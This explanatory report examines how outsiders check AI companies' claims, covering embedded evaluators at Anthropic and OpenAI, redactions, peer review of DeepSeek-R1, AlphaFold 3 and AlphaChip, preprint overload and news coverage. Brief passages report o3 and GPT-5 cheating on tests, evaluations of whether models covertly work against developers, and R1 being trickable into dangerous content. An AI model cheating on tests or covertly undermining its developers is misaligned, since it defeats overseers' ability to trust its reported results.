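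Testers who get access to a model before launch may not have enough time to evaluate it. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time with o3 than with OpenAI's earlier o1. METR thought o3 could score higher on benchmarks if testers put more effort into getting its best performance, so a hurried test gives a minimum for what a model can do. METR also noticed that o3 tended to cheat on tests, and a tester in a hurry might count such cheating as success.

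Some conclusions also depend on what the company tells the tester. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. METR also had other evidence, including an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning that found many cases of cheating but no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming.

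Outsiders can review a company's argument as well as its model. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) thought the report's evidence was inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also drew on private material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages it had removed from a public report.

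Testing a finished model shortly before release can miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks come from models a company already uses internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. To study those risks, evaluators have to see how the company works.

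### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and could use internal tools much as Anthropic's risk teams do.

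OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. Details of the terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the documents Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

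| Evaluator | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is planned | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
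| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
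| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyse the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

(Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards.)

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. METR published its first report from inside Anthropic on 5 November, a week after its staff finished work there, so any delay in that case was short.

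Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's terms fell far short of its promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with them.

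Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. But Transluce may tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently, but it can likewise report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

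METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

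The uncertainty is large. The main calculation gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models in the data gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

Inside access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but "about 2" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"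 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the missing material because it could help other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

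The redactions matter because outsiders disagree about the cause of the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that, in Epoch AI's public scores, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress did the same in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from that kind of training later, and AI systems doing research contributed little to the acceleration. The evidence METR saw may count against this explanation, but the public has to take METR's word for it. That is still better than taking Anthropic's, since METR does not sell Anthropic's models.

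None of these arrangements is meant to check the benchmark scores in a product announcement. The evaluators study safety and the pace of research, so a launch claim may go untested even when they have very good access.

### Results that outsiders can check without the system

Outsiders can check some claims without access to the model. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had discovered the origin of the "seeds" behind widely used American cryptography standards. The seeds are numbers from which anyone can derive the mathematical curves that the standards use. The National Security Agency had supplied them without explanation, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Claude found that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock.

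Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026). Anyone who knows the generator and the starting time can run the program and check whether it produces the published seed.

A match by luck is practically impossible. Each seed is 160 bits long, so there are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible values. If the clock counted seconds and someone tried every second in a decade, about 3 × 10⁸ starting points, the wrong generator would have less than a 1 in 10³⁹ chance of producing a particular seed. Valsorda could make this check without trusting Anthropic or using Claude, but it could not show that Claude did the work in under half an hour, as Anthropic said, or how much help Claude had.

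Outsiders can check the proofs in OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts without access to the unreleased model that produced them. Checking all of them by hand would take a long time, so a journalist might have to rely on a sample. If 10% of the manuscripts had serious errors, a random sample of 30 would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of including none of them. A clean sample of 30 would therefore be good evidence that fewer than about 72 manuscripts had serious errors, but it would not show that all 722 were sound.

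Readers can't tell from the number 722 how often the model succeeds. If it tried 1,000 problems, it solved about 72% of them. Its success rate would be below 0.1% if it tried a million. Readers also need to know how people chose the problems and whether they corrected the drafts. The dispute over the CRISPR-like enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 also involves the difference between a result and its origin.

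Outsiders can also analyse data that a company publishes about itself. In November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining losses of 13 models, which measure how badly each model predicted a fixed set of the company's own code before any further training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledging that the release would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

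Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 (1 − e^−0.022) and by about 14% a year afterwards (1 − e^−0.156).

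Anyone can repeat this calculation, but outsiders cannot repeat the measurements because the code and most of the models are private. The calculation also does not explain the change. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information is largely enough to explain it. gw thinks OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, then applied two years of ordinary research all at once in early 2026.

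Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's losses in December and noted that they leave out the reinforcement-learning stage of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

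### Who pays

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce is also taking no money from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space. Other evaluators have closer financial ties to the companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding such evaluation independently. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work at OpenAI looked a lot like contract work, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers.

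An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, which would require an auditor to withdraw over some of these relationships.

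An evaluator may soften a report to avoid losing access. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that this has not happened in any obvious way, but readers cannot see what an evaluator decided not to investigate. A tester who buys access like any other customer has less reason to soften a report but sees much less. Readers can judge this trade-off better if the terms of access are disclosed. The right to report refusals and redactions is especially useful, because the company then cannot hide that it withheld something.

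### Architecture, training data and cost

Even an excellent test of a closed model reveals little about how the company built it, because models with very different designs can give the same answers. Speed and price are also poor clues, since a company can run a model on more chips to speed it up or sell access below cost to win customers.

Tests can sometimes show that a particular text was in a model's training data. When Gemini reproduced a bug fix from little more than its identification number, the fix had evidently been in its training data. But models do not memorize most of their training data, so a model's failure to reproduce a text is only weak evidence that the text was absent. Questioning a model therefore cannot produce a full list of its sources.

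Evaluators can learn a model's architecture from its open weights, but not what it cost to train. For many language models, the number of calculations in training is roughly 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (pieces of text). A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations if the company trains it on 2 trillion tokens, and ten times as many if it uses 20 trillion. The file of weights is the same size in both cases, so evaluators can't tell from its size how much text the company used. Even if they knew the number of calculations, they would still need the price of the chips, the salaries and the spending on failed attempts to work out the total cost.

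Evaluators inside a company may see some of these figures, but the figures are among those the company most wants to protect. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as an example of material too commercially sensitive to publish.

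## What peer review adds, and what it misses

Referees, the outside specialists who carry out peer review, mostly read a manuscript rather than test a product as evaluators do. A journal's editor sends the manuscript to several referees, who write reports with questions and requests. The authors revise the paper and answer each point, and the editor decides whether to publish it, often after more than one round.

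*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), a study of chip design, shows how long peer review can take. Its preprint page dates from 2023, and the journal received the current version in March 2025. The authors revised it in September and November, and the journal accepted it in December. In the first round a referee suggested an extra experiment, which the authors ran, but in the second round the referees recommended leaving it out.

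Referees seldom rerun the work they judge. One did here, reproducing the results of an older method that the authors had used as a baseline. The code was public, and a run takes around ten hours on ordinary processors. But repeating the last stages of training for DeepSeek's R1, a large AI model, would cost about $294,000, even for a referee who already had the base model and all the data.

### DeepSeek-R1

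DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with its weights and a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. The reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Nature on 17 September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news story, describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. Nature published the referees' reports and the authors' replies with the paper, and now does so automatically for research papers submitted since 16 June 2025 (Nature, 2025).

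Guo and colleagues explain the training method in enough detail for others to try it. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program rewards the correct ones. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, while the rest earn nothing. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek trained an early version called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Its score on a school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

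The preprint had already described the method, so the review's contribution was the changes the authors made. According to Scientific American, they clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety, and reduced language that made the model sound human. The final paper still contains some of that language. It presents an "aha moment", in which the model writes "Wait, wait" and starts again, as evidence of "the power and beauty of RL" (reinforcement learning).

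The $294,000 training cost mentioned above first appeared in the supplementary material. It covers only turning an existing base model into R1. The base model had cost about $6 million, so the new figure is less than 5% of the total. The magazine nevertheless wrote in its subheading that DeepSeek had made the model "for $300,000", although the article gave both numbers. A referee can check whether such a sum is plausible. At $2 an hour per chip, for example, it would buy 147,000 chip-hours, which a specialist could compare with the training described in the paper. Confirming that DeepSeek used that many hours would require its computing logs, which referees don't normally inspect.

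Guo and colleagues rated the safety of R1 alone as "moderate", comparable with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found it safer when combined with a separate risk-control system. People who download the weights get the model without that system unless they add something similar. Guo and colleagues also acknowledged, as few companies do in an announcement, that users could trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that further training could remove its safeguards.

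DeepSeek published samples of its training data but not the full set. This mattered because staff at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. In their replies to the referees, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but accepted that the base model had probably absorbed AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, could not be completely sure the denial was true, but said that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it worked well enough without such copying. Those results make the denial more believable, but they don't prove how DeepSeek trained R1.

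Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", though he thought it too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the models (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). A researcher in AI governance was less satisfied, and in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* called for mandatory documentation of training data and for independent audits. DeepSeek's low score in the 2025 Transparency Index, three months after the Nature paper, also suggests that more disclosure is needed.

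Some questionable statistics also passed peer review. The paper's main table marks R1's score of 79.8% on the 2024 mathematics competition as statistically significant, though the previous version scored 78.1%. The gap is about half a problem out of 30, which is poor evidence that R1 would do better on new problems.

### AlphaFold 3

In May 2024 Nature published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA. The paper did not include the code. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that Roland Dunbrack, one of the referees, repeatedly asked for the code and never received it. He and other scientists protested in a letter to the journal on 14 May. In their view, the paper disclosed about as much as they would expect from an announcement on a company's website.

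Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 through a website that limited the number of predictions per day. Members of the Fraser Lab, an academic biology group, said that the site offered only 20 natural metabolites and ions and that they could not reproduce the paper's figures. Outsiders therefore could not test many of the predictions that would matter most to a drug company.

Nature defended the decision in two ways. According to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that the reasons were biosecurity and ethics. Nature also published an editorial which, in the Fraser Lab's hostile summary, argued that companies would stop publishing if journals held them to the usual rules. The lab replied that Nature's stamp of approval "bends easily to corporate interests".

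DeepMind had given a commercial reason, saying that the website balanced researchers' access against its business interests. A sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs. After the protest, DeepMind promised to release the program within six months. *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024) dates the release to 11 November. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but Nature's *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* reports that only academics could get the weights, and only on request.

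A referee privately asked for the code and didn't receive it, but within weeks of public criticism, DeepMind promised to release it. Nature could have required the code as a condition of publication, but DeepMind might then have taken the paper elsewhere or published only a blog post. Biosecurity was a better argument for screening the people who received the weights, as DeepMind later did, than for refusing the code to a referee.

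### A disputed method for designing chips

In June 2021, Google researchers published a paper in Nature on using reinforcement learning to lay out chips. The placement of macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays, affects a chip's speed and power use. The researchers wrote that in under six hours their method, later named AlphaChip, produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics".

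The program places the macros one at a time on a grid. Other software then adds the remaining parts and calculates a score from the length of the wires, the density of the parts and the congestion of the wiring. The lower the score, the higher the program's reward.

The authors promised to share their code on "reasonable request", and Google released a public version in January 2022, but Communications of the ACM reported that the release lacked some of the code and data needed to confirm the results. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested what was available and found that human designers and simulated annealing, a decades-old optimization method, did better than Google's method. Igor Markov, a chip-design specialist, reviewed the evidence in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* and accused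 Google's researchers of withholding critical steps and most of the inputs.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended the method on Google's behalf. They objected that Cheng's team had not let the program practise on other layouts first, which they compared to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They also said the team had run 26 data-collecting processes where Google ran 512, stopped training too early, and used designs for outdated manufacturing processes. Goldie and colleagues, who had an obvious interest of their own, added that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had not disclosed that he co-wrote one of the studies he reviewed.

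Nature attached an editor's note to the paper in September 2023 and began a second review. An expert who had reviewed the original paper retracted an article praising it, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. Goldie and colleagues say the journal finished its inquiry in April 2024, told them little needed correcting, and in September replaced the note with an addendum upholding the work. Markov said it had addressed none of the major concerns.

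In the updated study, Cheng and colleagues answered most of Google's objections. They used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024, raised the number of data-collecting processes to 256, doubled the training, and added designs for a more modern manufacturing process. One of these designs was Google's public test design, which they enlarged to two and four times its size.

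| Google's test design | AlphaChip's cost | AlphaChip's time | Annealing's cost | Annealing's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 133 macros | 0.761 | 55 hours | 0.750 | 11 hours |
| Doubled, 266 macros | 0.735 | 86 hours | 0.729 | 7 hours |
| Quadrupled, 532 macros | 0.707 | 189 hours | 0.693 | 10 hours |

The two methods' costs, where lower is better, differ by 2% or less, but AlphaChip took 5 to 19 times as long as annealing and needed eight graphics processors that annealing did not. The critics estimated that their equipment ran about 2.6 times slower than the set-up Google suggests. Allowing for that, AlphaChip would still take roughly two to seven times as long.

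Not every result favoured annealing. On MemPool Group, a large design, AlphaChip reached a slightly lower cost than annealing in one version (0.943 against 0.956). But the cost only weakly predicts the measurements of a finished chip. In 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design, its rank correlation was 0.40 with the final wire length and less than 0.1 with the measures of timing, where 1 is perfect agreement. Such small differences in cost therefore matter less than the final measurements, which Cheng and colleagues also published. They concluded that those measurements favour annealing and human designers overall.

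Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that the company uses it. Goldie and colleagues list 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of Google's AI chips, and MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, praises the technique in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Google is unlikely to put bad layouts in such expensive products, but outsiders can't compare those layouts with what another method would have produced. In a blind test Google ran in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with some ties. Goldie and colleagues say the software licences forbid them to publish the details.

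Patrick Madden, another chip-design researcher, told Communications of the ACM that Google could settle the question by running the public benchmarks itself. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders. Peer-reviewed papers now exist on both sides of the dispute.

### Months for a review, weeks for a release

R1 was on the market for eight months before its reviewed paper appeared. In that time, OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Meta released Llama 4. The updated chip study spent almost nine months in review. At the average pace in the 2025 catalogue, an AI developer would have released about nine models, counting variants, in that period.

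Comparisons with rivals go out of date fastest. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of testers on 30 September 2026. In *Google Is Already Having Problems With Its Latest AI Model*, Wright (2026) reports that Google's post ranked it level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark. By November, Artificial Analysis was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a referee had taken two months to approve Google's comparison, OpenAI would already have replaced the model used as the baseline.

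A training method stays useful for longer. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might owe something to DeepSeek's R1. Most of that influence must have come from the preprint, since the reviewed paper didn't appear until September.

### Preprints and arXiv

Many AI companies post their technical reports on arXiv, a free online archive of preprints. Its moderators check that a submission is on a suitable subject and meets basic scholarly standards, but they do not send it to referees or ask the authors for missing data. An arXiv paper can look like a journal article, with an abstract and a long list of references, and still be entirely the company's own account. For this reason, Wikipedia treats most preprints as self-published.

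arXiv also holds reviewed work. The page for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) began with the January preprint and now carries an expanded version that includes the training cost. The page for the chip study likewise holds the version its journal accepted. Readers therefore have to check whether a journal or conference has accepted the version they are reading. Researchers can also use a lack of peer review to attack work they dispute. Goldie and colleagues complained that the first test of AlphaChip had not been peer reviewed, but they posted that reply on arXiv themselves.

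AI has made papers much quicker to write, and the archive is struggling to keep up. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in November that October's submissions had still reached 42,152, then a record. A limit on each submitter does little to reduce the total if the extra papers come from many different people, or if co-authors take turns submitting.

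Conferences, which do use referees, have the same problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its last two editions, and its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. At three reports per paper, that means about 5,000 reports instead of 2,400. The program committee said in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It now limits authors to five submissions, publishes the submissions under their authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work. The video gives referees some evidence that a person understands the proof, but they still have to check that the proof is correct.

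Referees may also use AI, and STOC allows it. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues against a simple ban, given the number of papers, but asks the makers of reviewing tools to disclose what they treat as signs of good science. Authors will tailor their papers to what the tool rewards, much as AI companies tune their models to a popular benchmark. Even before the latest surge, *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, Barwich and colleagues, 2025) asked whether the system was useful and sustainable.

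### Which claims benefit most

Peer review works best when the manuscript can contain all the evidence a referee needs to check the result. If software has already checked a mathematical proof, the referee can focus on whether the formal statement matches the announced theorem and whether the theorem is new.

An outside test can check the performance of an available product faster and more directly than peer review. A referee can still improve the company's own figures by asking for the test configuration or a fairer baseline. Nobody could demand either from Intel when it described the Pentium 4 in its own journal.

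The AlphaFold 3 and chip-design papers both made claims about systems that outsiders could not fully examine. Referees have to take much of the evidence for such claims on trust, so the words "published in Nature" can make readers more confident than they should be. A published review file may show whether the referees had the code and data, which matters a good deal for such claims.

Referees can also get a company to make claims about development that it would otherwise not have published, as they may have done with R1's training cost. That figure is more useful than none, and other specialists can now debate it, but it is still DeepSeek's own claim.

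## How journalists should report company claims

Most people learn about a new AI product from a news story. Reporters often write that story on the day of the announcement, when only the company's own figures are available.

### What studies of coverage have found

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles started from a company's product, initiative or announcement. People from industry made up 33% of the individual sources, almost twice the share from universities. The researchers also found that the coverage often amplified "self-interested assertions of AI's value and potential".

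These figures show how far companies set the agenda in 2018. An article that starts from a product launch can still examine the product closely, so the figures do not measure how often journalists left claims untested.

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, one of the three researchers, returned to the subject in 2024 in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He cited a Canadian study that found very few critical voices in established media, and a review of 30 published studies that found "largely positive evaluations" of AI. He concluded that reporters often take claims about the technology at face value. Many computer scientists have the opposite impression and complained to him privately about relentlessly negative stories full of killer robots. Most of the studies he cited predate the surge of interest in generative AI.

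Two later papers found less hype. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the three newspapers treated AI as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, and covered conflicts among governments, companies, experts and citizens. Magalhães still thought journalists had "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" by presenting AI as inevitable.

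Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined three leading American dailies in the year before generative AI took off and found a mostly cautious tone. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Quoting outsiders may make an article more careful, but reporters may also seek them out mainly when they already have doubts.

These two papers cover large national newspapers, which can afford specialist reporters, and neither covers anything later than 2023. They also measure themes and tone, and a cautious article about AI and jobs can still repeat an unchecked benchmark score. Their results are therefore compatible with Nielsen's complaint.

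In 2026, Felix Simon, a researcher who has studied AI and the news for years, saw a trend of reporters accepting developers' claims without serious scrutiny, according to Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*. This is his informed impression and isn't based on a count. Research provides fairly good evidence that companies influence what reporters cover, but no reliable figure for how many claims go untested.

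### Why reporters seldom test claims

Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow that the biggest problem is speed. The 2025 catalogue by Baack and colleagues lists a new release about every two and a half days on average. A story published even a day late loses much of its value to a newsroom, and reporters have usually moved on to the next product by the time anyone knows whether the last one worked.

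Companies often brief chosen reporters early under an embargo, which is an agreement to publish nothing before a set time. This gives reporters more time to read the documents and prepare questions, but the agreement may prevent them from showing the material to an outside specialist. Because all the outlets publish at once, reporters are also under pressure to finish checking by then. Reporters who depend on a company for interviews and early access also have a reason not to annoy it, and outside evaluators face a similar problem.

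Testing also takes money and expertise. Suppose a benchmark has 200 programming problems, an AI agent processes two million tokens on each, and the company charges $5 per million tokens. One run would cost $2,000, and running the leading rival at the same price would bring the total to $4,000. Few editors would approve that for a single article, and someone would still have to set up both systems properly.

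Even journalists who work with AI tools can find the makers' claims hard to judge. Nadja Schaetz and her colleagues observed local newsrooms during an Associated Press project that supplied five of them with AI-supported tools. According to *The Dynamics of the AI Rollout in Newsrooms*, snurb.info's notes on her 2024 talk, they saw the difficulty of knowing whether claims about AI were true as the main problem, more than exaggerated expectations.

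### What reporting can add

Benchmarks measure a system's answers, but reporters can also find out whether people or software did the work, who paid for the test, and whether customers still use the product six months later. In 2022, for example, The Information reported that people were manually completing many of the purchases made through the shopping app Nate. American authorities charged its founder almost three years later.

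Reporters can also run small tests, which are better at exposing a false claim than at confirming a true one. Workado advertised that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. If that had been true for ordinary marketing copy, the chance of three or more errors in ten texts would have been less than 0.1%. At the 53% accuracy the FTC cited for non-academic text, the chance is about 92%. A reporter with ten suitable texts could therefore have found strong evidence against the advertisement in an afternoon.

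Ten correct answers would have been much weaker evidence in Workado's favour. A detector that is right 90% of the time gets all ten right in about 35% of such tests (0.9¹⁰). The reporter also has to choose the kind of text the company says its product can handle, or the company can fairly object to the test.

### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude did so "autonomously" and "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

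The search began with a single prompt asking for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 letters, in the DNA beside one enzyme's gene.

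Anthropic named its find ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Human scientists showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce separate short RNA molecules when a virus infects a bacterium. CRISPR, the basis of a powerful gene-editing tool, also first attracted attention as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA, but nobody knows what ART does or has shown that it can edit genes.

Anthropic also published a technical report, so reporters had more to work with than usual. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search that ran "without human intervention", followed by a phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Anthropic's post, however, said the scientists' role "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran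 a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares these passages. The two accounts may be consistent, if the post referred only to the search, but someone who read only the post would probably underestimate how much people did.

Carl Zimmer of The New York Times interviewed biologists and learned of unpublished research that no Anthropic document could have described. His story of 27 September ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In it, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons", after the unusually large viruses that carry them. It had also regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared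 unpublished information with it.

Mestre told the Times he worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts. Another scientist, Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes, said, "Many of us know about these systems."

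CNN followed on 8 October with a story by Hunt (2026), *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre told CNN that his work and Anthropic's were "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more human direction and existing knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggested. According to Recul, Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

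Mestre's account and Anthropic's reply can both be true, because Anthropic was talking about published work and Mestre's was unpublished. Dated drafts of his dissertation could show that his team knew of the repeats first, but only someone with access to Anthropic's records could check whether the information had reached Claude's training data.

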